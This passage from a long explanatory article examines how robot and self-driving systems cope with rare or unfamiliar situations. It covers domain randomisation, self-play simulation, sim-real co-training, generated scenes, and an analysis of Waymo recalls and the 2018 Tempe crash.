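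A closed-loop comparison would be more convincing. *OpenLongTail* (2026) runs one in simulation. It further trains a driving model on either random recordings or rare events, then tests it on work zones, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and complex junctions. Its collision rates include 12.5% for junctions and 5.6% overall. A single crash would produce both figures if the test had 8 junction scenes and 18 scenes in total, so a test of this kind may need many more scenes to rank the training sets reliably.

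The size of the network can also limit how much new data helps. Naumann and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that with large data sets, a larger network improved faster than a smaller one in lane keeping, lane changes and turns. A team that adds rare events to a small network's training data may therefore underestimate their value.

### Spending a fixed budget

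For a robot arm learning one task, the evidence favours adding new places first, with a different object in each. How long to stay in each place depends on how long it takes to move. Suppose a team has 40 hours, each demonstration takes a minute, and setting up in a new room takes 20 minutes. The team can record 50 demonstrations in each of 34 places, or 110 in each of 18. Going by Lin and colleagues' results, the first plan is clearly better, because the extra demonstrations per place in the second would add almost nothing.

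If each move takes four hours, the same budget covers about 8 places with 50 demonstrations each or nearly 7 with 110. Staying longer therefore means visiting only about one fewer place, and the extra time is best spent on more objects. Lin and colleagues found that using several objects per place improved performance when there were few places, but made almost no difference when there were 16. Varying the starting positions of the gripper and the objects takes almost no extra time in either case.

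A robot that must do many tasks also needs training data from a variety of tasks, and the team should record several tasks in each place so that the background does not indicate which one to do. The team should add data from other robots later, and mainly when it covers places or tasks that the team could not record itself. Several people can share the recording if they work at a similar speed.

The advice for driving is less certain because there is less closed-loop evidence. A team that already has many hours of ordinary driving should probably spend the next part of its budget on situations that are rare in its recordings, while keeping enough ordinary driving in the training data. It should choose those situations based on failures in closed-loop tests, since choosing the scenes where the network was most uncertain worked worse than choosing scenes at random.

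## Can simulation supply the variety that real data lacks?

A simulator can produce data from a thousand different kitchens in an afternoon, far faster than anyone could record real ones, because software can change the scene between attempts. It can also stage near-collisions that would endanger people on a public road. The program already holds the exact position of every object, so people don't have to label the images.

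A simulator's images are cruder than real ones, and its physics leaves out effects such as gear slack, wear and bending. Engineers call this difference the reality gap. A controller trained only in simulation faces a distribution shift as soon as it is used in the real world.

Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by measuring the real machine and adjusting the simulator to match, but this is slow, and the simulator always leaves out some effects. Domain randomisation instead varies the simulator's appearance and physics so widely during training that the real world falls within the range the controller has experienced.

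### Randomising the simulator

The method has four steps:

1. The engineer lists the properties in which the simulator may differ from reality, such as colours, lighting, camera position, friction, weight and motor delay.
2. The engineer sets a lowest and a highest value for each property.
3. At the start of each episode (one simulated attempt at the task), software picks a random value for every property from its range.
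4. The training procedure adjusts a single controller to do well on average across all the episodes. The controller usually doesn't receive the chosen values as inputs.

Pomerleau had varied ALVINN's synthetic roads in much the same way in 1988, and Sadeghi and Levine had used varied simulated scenes to train a small drone to avoid collisions in corridors. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the idea also worked for tasks that require precision. They trained networks to find an object on a table from a single webcam image. The networks only detected objects, and ordinary motion-planning software used their output to move a robot arm.

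Software covered every surface in the simulated scenes with a random colour, a blend of two colours or a chequered pattern, so the scenes looked nothing like a real laboratory. It also varied the lights, placed up to ten other objects on the table, moved the camera within a 10 by 5 by 10 centimetre box and tilted it by up to about 6 degrees.

On real images, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. The robot then picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some on very cluttered tables.

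The variety of the scenes mattered more than their number. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell significantly when the images used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. With 1,000 sets, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000. Varying one feature of the scenes also helped mainly with changes in that feature. When Tobin and colleagues left the other objects out of the training scenes, the average error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres, even though the textures and lights still varied.

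### How wide should the ranges be?

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a gripper with two fingers has to lift a cup of mass m. If the friction coefficient is μ, each finger must press with a force of at least

F = mg/(2μ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 300-gram cup with a friction coefficient of 0.3, that is 4.9 newtons.

If friction in the simulator varies only from 0.4 to 0.6, a force of 3.7 newtons holds every simulated cup, but a controller that has learned to use this force will drop the real cup. If friction varies from 0.1 to 1, the controller needs 14.7 newtons to hold the most slippery cup, so it grips every cup three times as hard as the real one requires. If the simulated cups also collapse at 10 newtons, training can't find a single force that works for all of them.

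Ranges that are too narrow fail to cover real conditions, while ranges that are too wide make the controller over-cautious or the task impossible to learn. The engineer can't tell the right width in advance, because that would require knowing how the simulator differs from the world. A controller with a memory can handle wider ranges because it can adjust during the task, for example by gripping gently and tightening its fingers if it detects a slip.

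### Widening the ranges automatically

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used such a memory and let software set the ranges. Their team at OpenAI trained a controller for a five-fingered robot hand by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, works as follows:

1. Every property starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real robot. The ranges have no width at all.
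2. In some episodes, the software picks one property and sets it to the edge of its current range. It draws the other properties at random from theirs.
3. Once it has enough results for that edge, the software averages them. If the controller did well, the edge moves outwards by a fixed step. If it did badly, the edge moves inwards.
4. The remaining episodes draw all properties from the current ranges and supply further training.

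The ranges widen only as fast as the controller learns to cope with them. The team first tested the method on a simpler task, turning a block in the hand to one requested orientation after another. An attempt ended when the hand reached 50 successes, dropped the block or ran out of time. Each controller had 500 attempts in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

| Ranges | Average successes, simulation | Average successes, real hand |
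|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, narrow | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, wide | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, widest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the controller trained with hand-set ranges and the one trained with "wide" automatic ranges, because both trained for the same time on the same amount of hardware. They did about equally well in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges achieved about five times as many successes on the real hand. The "widest" controller also trained for longer and on more computers, so its lead doesn't come from the ranges alone. By the paper's measure, its typical range was about twice as wide as the widest that the controller with hand-set ranges could handle.

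An earlier OpenAI controller that used hand-set ranges had averaged 18.8 successes, but only 4.0 when the team tested it again after changing the robot hand and its surroundings. Hand-set ranges can work, but someone has to retune them when the machine changes.

Akkaya and colleagues also trained new controllers with the ranges fixed at various widths from the start. Controllers with wider fixed ranges took longer to train, and all of them learned more slowly than those trained with the automatic method. The team suspects that if the task were hard enough and the ranges wide enough, a controller would never succeed often enough to begin learning.

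### The Rubik's Cube results

For the Rubik's Cube, a standard program worked out the sequence of moves, and the learned controller only had to carry them out with the fingers. The test sequence had 43 moves: 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. Almost every scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns. In most tests, the team used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. Each controller had ten attempts.

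| Training | How the system sensed the faces | Average moves completed | At least half the sequence | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same controller | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

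The best controller completed the whole 43-move sequence in two of its ten attempts. If all the moves were equally difficult, a 20% success rate would require about 96% reliability on each one. The controller was trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

The camera system shows that simulator results can be misleading without randomisation. A version trained on unvaried images misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real images, roughly what random guessing would give (about 127 degrees). With randomisation, the average errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

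The memory also appears to have worked as intended. In simulated tests, the hand took about 1.6 seconds longer on its first flip than on later ones, and it slowed down again after the researchers wiped the controller's memory. They could often tell from the memory's contents whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, although they hadn't explicitly trained the controller to store this. The real hand could still make some moves while wearing a rubber glove or with several fingers tied together, but the team didn't measure how often.

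### Learning to drive among copies of itself

Simulating a driver who cuts in requires other road users who react, which changes to friction or lighting don't provide. In self-play, these road users are copies of one controller. Each copy learns by reinforcement learning while the others drive around it, so the traffic improves as the controller does. The method needs no recordings of human driving.

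In 2025, researchers at Apple built Gigaflow, a system that applied self-play to driving on a very large scale. *Pictura* (2026) notes that this kind of training needs a simulator that can compute billions of steps. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), Gigaflow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road.

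That figure comes from a self-play test, where the surrounding traffic was made up of copies of the same controller. Copies can develop shared habits that people don't have. For example, if two cars meet at a gap between parked vans, the copies might all learn that the car on the uphill side goes first. This rule would prevent collisions between copies, but a human driver wouldn't know it. *SPACeR* (2025) lists such divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play controllers on real roads. It brings human data back in by rewarding the controller for behaving as a model of human driving predicts.

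The variety of Gigaflow's traffic was also limited. One network controlled the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, with extra inputs to make them behave differently. *SHRED* (2026) points out that they all moved according to the same simplified vehicle model. A pedestrian modelled this way can't step sideways off the kerb. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own way of moving.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* worked towards reproducing Gigaflow with publicly available software, with the eventual aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Its controllers did not reach Gigaflow's level, which suggests that the method is hard to repeat. This is not a failed replication, however, because the paper changed the training in major ways and did not try to match the benchmark scores.

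The most serious limit is sensing. To run fast enough, the simulator produces no images. It gives each controller exact information about the road and the traffic, which *Pictura* says hardly any on-board sensors could supply. Gigaflow's training therefore includes a wide variety of traffic but no variation in how things look. Its controller was not trained to tell from camera images whether a dark shape ahead is a tyre or a shadow, as a real car must.

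Two projects from 2026 add simple images to simulation with little loss of speed. *Pictura* draws the simulated scene's boxes and lines from a camera's viewpoint, without realistic surfaces. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* takes a similar approach and argues that a controller can learn robust driving without photorealistic images. A car that uses such a controller still needs a way to relate real camera images, with their glare and dirt, to what the controller learned from the simple ones.

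### Combining simulated practice with real demonstrations

A robot arm can learn from a few real demonstrations as well as from simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied AgiBot World, compared three ways of using the two sources. The real arm's four tasks were putting an object in a bowl, pushing the cube of a named colour, opening a drawer and closing a drawer.

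The simplest method was behaviour cloning on 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. A second method added 1,000 simulated demonstrations, which software generated by adapting the real ones. The third, RL-Co, started from the controller that the second method produced and let it practise in the simulator by reinforcement learning. In this stage, the training procedure minimised

total loss = L_RL + β × L_real

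L_RL falls as the controller earns more reward in the simulator, and L_real is its error in copying the real demonstrations. β sets how much L_real counts. Without L_real, the controller would gradually adapt to the simulator and lose its ability to handle real images.

These are the success rates on the real arm for the vision-language-action model π0.5:

| Task | Real demonstrations | Real and simulated demonstrations | RL-Co |
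|---|---|---|---|
| Put object in bowl | 71.9% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Push named cube | 0% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| Open drawer | 0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |
| Close drawer | 35.0% | 95.0% | 100% |

Shi, Chen and colleagues also tested changes to the bowl task in *Beyond Imitation*, a workshop version of the paper. They used kinds of objects that were not in the real demonstrations, and starting positions that moved the robot's hand by 5 centimetres and turned it by 30 degrees.

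| Training | Familiar conditions | Unseen objects | Drop (points) | Unseen starting positions | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations | 71.9% | 25.0% | 46.9 | 40.0% | 31.9 |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 68.8% | 31.3% | 37.5 | 55.0% | 13.8 |
| RL-Co | 81.3% | 56.3% | 25.0 | 70.0% | 11.3 |

The simulated demonstrations did not help with the bowl task under familiar conditions, but they more than halved the drop in performance from new starting positions. Later practice in the simulator, where the controller could make and correct its own mistakes, helped most with unseen objects.

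The team also tested whether RL-Co did better only because it had more simulated data. For the drawer-opening task, they trained a controller to imitate recordings of another controller that had already practised in the simulator, keeping the total amount of simulated experience roughly the same as RL-Co's. The imitating controller succeeded in 20% of attempts, compared with 65% for RL-Co.

The real demonstrations remained essential. Without them, a controller trained in the simulator succeeded in only 6.3% of attempts at the bowl task, and randomising the simulated scene's appearance raised this to just 10.9%. This was a limited test of domain randomisation, because it varied only the scene's appearance and used only 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds, far less variety than Tobin and colleagues had found necessary.

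Shi and colleagues trained each controller only once and used a single type of arm. They tested 20 combinations of object and new starting position, so the 15-point gap between the second method and RL-Co amounts to three combinations. The simulator handled only rigid objects, so it could not have represented a towel or a bag of rice. Within these limits, simulation was well worth the effort. Building the simulator took about one working day for all four tasks, and on the drawer-opening task RL-Co did better with 20 real demonstrations than behaviour cloning did with 200.

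### Scenes from a learned generator

Someone has to build every object in an ordinary simulator, so a team that never thinks of a loose horse will not include one. A learned world model removes much of this work. It is a network trained on video to predict what the camera will see next, given what the car does, and it can generate new scenes on request.

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system of this kind built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change the car's actions to find out what would have happened if it had driven on instead of yielding. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or use words to request a change such as snow, fog or a different time of day. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and an elephant. The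 system generates laser-scanner readings as well as camera images, and it can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene as the car's sensors would record it.

A generator also overcomes a weakness of earlier methods that rebuild a recorded drive in three dimensions. Those methods have no images of places the original car never passed, so their output degrades badly if the simulated car takes a very different route. A generator can fill in the missing parts, but only with plausible guesses, much as Pomerleau's software did on a small scale at the edges of ALVINN's shifted images.

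It is hard to check how realistic these guesses are. An engineer can generate the next few seconds of a recorded drive and compare them with what the sensors recorded, or test several controllers in simulation and in reality to see whether they rank the same way. Shi and colleagues did something similar to the second check with successive versions of their robot controllers, and real success generally rose with simulated success. Neither check is possible for an encounter with a tornado, which no Waymo car has ever recorded. Waymo's article shows sample scenes but gives no measurement of realism. Waymo claims the most realism for scenes converted from real videos, where the generator has the least to fill in.

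The generator's variety is also limited by its training data. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can add things that are missing from Waymo's own recordings, but its training data has gaps too. It has probably learned from many videos of elephants, but few of an elephant turning towards a car's headlights at night. If it gets the animal's next step wrong, the image may look just as convincing. The simulated laser readings have even less support from those videos, since ordinary videos contain none and Waymo had to train the system further to produce them. Engineers also still have to think of a rare scenario, such as meeting an elephant, before they can request it.

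Generated scenes could also introduce new shortcuts. NVIDIA's driving networks once learned to steer by the distortions in their altered images. If a generator leaves faint flaws in its images, and a team uses it only to create emergency scenes, a network could learn to brake when it detects the flaws. Generating ordinary scenes as well would weaken the link between the flaws and braking.

Such scenes may look right without improving driving on real roads, and Waymo's article doesn't compare cars trained with and without them. It mentions nearly 200 million miles (320 million kilometres) of driverless travel, but that record reflects all of the company's work, including its real recordings and older simulators. The article also presents the generated scenes partly as a safety test, and a scene can help find faults even if nobody trains on it.

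Shi and colleagues used Cosmos-Transfer, a video generator from NVIDIA, to make 1,000 altered versions of their real robot-arm demonstrations of the bowl task, changing the appearance but keeping the movements. The controller trained on both the originals and the altered versions succeeded in 67.2% of attempts, compared with 71.9% for the one trained on the originals alone. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the generated videos brought no measurable benefit. But this test was under familiar conditions, where extra visual variety helps least.

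## What has gone wrong on public roads, and was unfamiliarity the cause?

Waymo's generated scenes include a flooded street, but in April 2026 one of its empty cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and was swept away (The Washington Times, 2026). Unfamiliarity may not have been the cause, because the car had detected the water and slowed down before it drove in. Distribution shift is still plausible, since floods are rare and the training data may contain few of them.

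To attribute a failure to distribution shift, an investigator needs evidence that the training data or the tests contained few or no examples of the situation. The best evidence would come from searching the training data, then adding examples of the situation, retraining the controller with nothing else changed, and replaying the incident in simulation. Without such evidence, other explanations remain possible. Dirt may have blocked a sensor, or a programmer may have given two rules the wrong priorities. The controller may also have had plenty of examples and learned a shortcut from them.

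Companies rarely publish evidence that would show whether unfamiliarity caused a failure. In December 2025, Waymo described its driving software as a large learned model that interprets the sensor readings, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car, which other software then checks. That description doesn't show which part was responsible for a particular failure. Carmakers and operators must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, on a form with a field for the cause. Waymo left that field blank in its reports on school buses, floods and construction zones.

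The reports do help show whether the car failed to perceive something, predict what would happen or decide what to do. A failure to perceive an odd object suggests unfamiliarity more strongly than a bad decision about an object the car identified correctly. But this evidence is only indirect, since a learned controller can also decide badly because it had few examples to learn from.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

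In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board conducted an outside investigation, examining the car's data and software design, and published its report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road.

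The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to reduce false alarms, and the car covered about 19 metres in that second. The board gave the probable cause as the safety driver looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It also criticised how Uber managed safety.

The board's report is good evidence that the designers failed to account for a situation. It is weaker evidence about the training data, because the finding concerns the software's assumptions. More recordings of people pushing bicycles might have improved the classification, but the software would still have discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

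### Five Waymo recalls

A recall of driverless cars is usually a software update or a new restriction on where they drive. Waymo announced five between December 2025 and November 2026:

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving on before a school bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm | 3,067 | Software update, November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for floods on faster roads | 3,791 | Restrictions, with a final remedy to follow |
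| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Restrictions, with a final remedy to follow |
| November 2026 | Moving off against a police officer's signal | 4,488 | Software update, November 2026 |

The counts include every vehicle with the affected software, whether or not it ever made the mistake. Many cars appear in several rows, so adding the counts would overstate the total. News reports also round the counts differently. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) gives both "more than 3,000" and "nearly 4,000" for the flood recall.

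### School buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights stop flashing. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped but sometimes drove on too early. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo car that came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes a feature that keeps the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, so the car moved off to clear the road.

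The cars had therefore responded to the bus, but made a bad decision because of a faulty prediction. Waymo found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. It updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November so that waiting for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

An unfamiliar object alone doesn't explain this fault. The feature that kept cars out of the way predated the August release, but Waymo saw the fault only after the release. Testing before the release evidently didn't prevent the fault, though Waymo's report doesn't describe what the tests covered. A software change can also cause a distribution shift inside the car. If one part of the software learned to make decisions using another part's old predictions, the new predictions may be unfamiliar inputs even when the street is the same. That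 would fit this case, but Waymo's report doesn't establish that it happened.

The update may not have solved the problem. NHTSA opened a review of the recall in November 2026 because most of the known incidents had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, slightly fewer than the original recall. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the review is partly meant to find the causes of the later incidents, so NHTSA has not yet officially determined the cause.

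At least one later incident may have involved a human mistake that more training data for the car would not have corrected. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so its article is weaker evidence than a federal filing.

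Waymo said in response to the review that it had received no citations for school bus violations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a citation requires someone to see or record the violation. Federal investigators are also examining a January accident in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

### The San Francisco power cut

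In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand, according to Head Topics.

Waymo said that month that its cars were designed to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 such lights on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm what it should do. So many cars sent requests at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars obstructed the streets.

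By this account, the cars could handle an unlit traffic light, but the number of cars requesting remote help at the same time was unfamiliar, and no camera image would have shown it. A team could train its controller on thousands of junctions with unlit lights and still not find this fault. To find it, the team would have to test the whole service, including the remote staff, with much of the city's power off.

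### Floods

The San Antonio car was on a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep and continued at reduced speed. Waymo describes the general fault the same way, saying that on faster roads its cars slowed but did not stop after detecting such water.

The car had therefore detected the danger but responded wrongly. Waymo's engineers had foreseen floods and prepared the software to recognise water that might be impassable. The training data or tests may still have included too few floods on fast roads to show that slowing down was not enough, but the report gives no evidence either way.

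Choosing when to stop is difficult even after the car has detected the water. Suppose that driving into impassable water is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly and blocking a lane. If the probability that the water is impassable is p, the car should stop when

1,000 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above about 0.1%. A car that follows this rule will often stop for water that turns out to be harmless. The rule also requires accurate estimates of very small probabilities, and engineers would need thousands of comparable scenes to check an estimate of 0.1%. Rare data can therefore matter for the decision as well as for recognising the water.

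Waymo first responded by changing its operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to operate. On the day of the incident, it restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This made the cars less likely to encounter a flood but did not improve how they handled one. NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

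Despite the restrictions, a Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company paused its service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Engadget describes the earlier remedy as a software update, but Waymo's filing lists only weather restrictions and map changes.

On 18 November, the cars made the opposite mistake in San Francisco when they stopped in flooded streets and blocked traffic during the heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that at least five cars got stuck. One stopped in the lane with the shallowest water, which left other drivers no good way past. Another stood still for half an hour before remote staff could move it to the right-hand lane.

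A more cautious setting could explain why cars stopped in November although one drove on in April, but the published accounts don't establish this. Waymo resumed service the next day and suspended it again on 23 November, before the next storms.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

The freeway cases provide the clearest evidence of a perception failure. One Waymo car drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

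On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a bad decision and the second a failure to perceive, so the explanation doesn't establish whether unfamiliarity was the cause. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that a passenger in another incident that month said his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights.

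Unfamiliarity is a plausible contributor here. Waymo had offered freeway rides only since November 2025, and construction zones differ in their signs, cones and layout. But the company has not published how many construction zones its training data contained, or how its cars behaved in the ones they handled correctly.

Five of the 13 events happened on one day and seven on another. Cars with the same software may all make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers would vary. The events may therefore represent only a few separate weaknesses.

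Waymo's June update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority than other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. This is useful even in an unfamiliar zone, because the car can slow down without first confirming that it is in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

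The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three happened even though Waymo had restricted its cars on 6 November to keep them away from closed lanes. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reports in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* that police cars, work vehicles or cones marked the closed lanes.

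In another incident that month, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the car drove briefly on the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Even if the car had identified every vehicle correctly, it would still have needed to understand why the police were driving slowly side by side.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets but continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

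Waymo filed its recall for closed lanes on 19 November. It told Engadget that the month's two recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". When Rivers wrote on 30 November, the company was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes, and its cars were still off the freeways.

### An officer hidden from view

The other November recall followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. Tiền Phong reports that the car recognised the officer's signal and stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and when the traffic cleared, the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle.

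Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a federal crash record, probably describes the same accident, which happened in Austin in May 2026. The recorded speed was 8 miles per hour (13 kilometres per hour), and nobody reported an injury. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

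The car correctly perceived the officer's signal to stop but did not keep obeying it. Traffic often hides people from a car's sensors, but it rarely hides an officer who has just told the car to stop. Recordings of such cases might have taught a learned controller to wait. A written rule to obey the last signal until the officer gives a new one might also have worked.

### Repairing one situation at a time

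Waymo's cars again passed school buses, entered floods and drove into closed freeway lanes after the company had tried to prevent each of these mistakes. This would be expected if each repair covered only some of the situations that lead to the mistake. A closed freeway lane, for example, can appear as a sign at a ramp, a gap between cones or a row of police cars, and the car has to notice different things in each case. Engineers who repair each case after it happens will always be behind, because the long tail contains more cases than the fleet has encountered.

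But recurrence doesn't prove that the repairs failed. Suppose an update halves the chance that a car will enter a closed lane when it encounters one, but the fleet grows and encounters three times as many closed lanes. The number of incidents would still rise by 50%. Waymo's fleet was growing during 2026, and the company added freeway service in Miami in May and in Austin in September.

The raw counts are therefore hard to interpret. Waymo's report on the June recall lists 13 entries into construction zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The November count is 11 entries into closed lanes in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The counts are similar, but the categories are not identical, and Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring. A fair comparison would need the number of closures the cars met in each period and the share they entered.

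A repeated mistake may also have a new cause. A change to the prediction software caused the school-bus fault in 2025, but the remote worker's error led to a similar violation in 2026. Even if the cause is the same, it need not be a lack of training data, since wrong priorities in the software could also produce repeated mistakes.

### How the crash rate can be low

Waymo answers criticism of these incidents by saying that its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers, according to Scripps News. In June, CNN counted hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, including running red lights and driving towards oncoming traffic. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the great majority of rides were uneventful.

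Outside evidence supports the claim that serious crashes are rare, but not the exact figure of 95%. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. But accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road. Crashes can triple while the rate falls if, for example, the distance driven grows fourfold and the rate drops by a quarter.

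A 2024 study of insurance claims by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles (40.7 million kilometres) of driverless travel and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Using the insurer's data made the comparison less dependent on Waymo's own records, but the study was not independent of the company. The study also predates Waymo's public freeway rides.

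Driverless cars can have a low overall crash rate and still handle one situation badly. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 serious crashes, one of them in a closed lane, and driverless cars have five, two of them in closed lanes. The driverless cars would have 95% fewer serious crashes overall but twice as many in closed lanes. Road workers would have good reason to worry, even if passengers were much safer.

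Failures in rare situations also barely affect averages over all trips. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, or roughly 2.9 million in 40 days. Eleven entries into closed lanes in that time amount to about one per 260,000 trips. But most trips never pass a closed freeway lane, so the risk per closed lane encountered must be much higher. If the cars had encountered 1,000 closed lanes, for instance, they would have entered about 1% of them.

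The average also depends on when the cars drive. Waymo suspends its service in severe storms, while many people keep driving. Staying off flooded streets is sensible, but it makes the crash rate weak evidence of how the cars would perform there.

None of the 11 entries led to a collision or injury, so they do not appear in crash statistics. Eleven is too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if each entry carried an independent 24% chance of a collision, there would be no collisions in 11 entries about 5% of the time.

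## Can a controller recognise an unfamiliar situation, and what can it do then?

Repairing failures one at a time would matter less if a car or robot could detect that a situation was unlike its training data and switch to safer behaviour. It would need to detect this in time and have a response that is safer than carrying on. Detection alone is not enough, since the Waymo car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio had already detected the water.

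### Why a network's own confidence is a poor alarm

Many networks output a probability for each possible action, and it is tempting to treat a low probability as the alarm. Suppose a network decides whether to brake by adding up weighted features of the image. It turns the total, z, into a probability of braking:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If a stopped lorry in the training images typically gives z = 2, the network brakes for it with a probability of 88%. If low sun on a wet road produces the same features five times as strongly, z is 10 and the probability is 99.995%, although the training data contains no such image. The formula measures how far an image is from the dividing line between braking and not braking, which depends little on how far the image is from the training data.

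A low probability can also be a false alarm. If half the recorded drivers turn left at a fork and half turn right, a well-trained network gives each direction a probability of 50%, even on a road it has learned thoroughly. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from variation in the data. Uncertainty from a lack of data is called epistemic, and an alarm for unfamiliar situations should detect this second kind.

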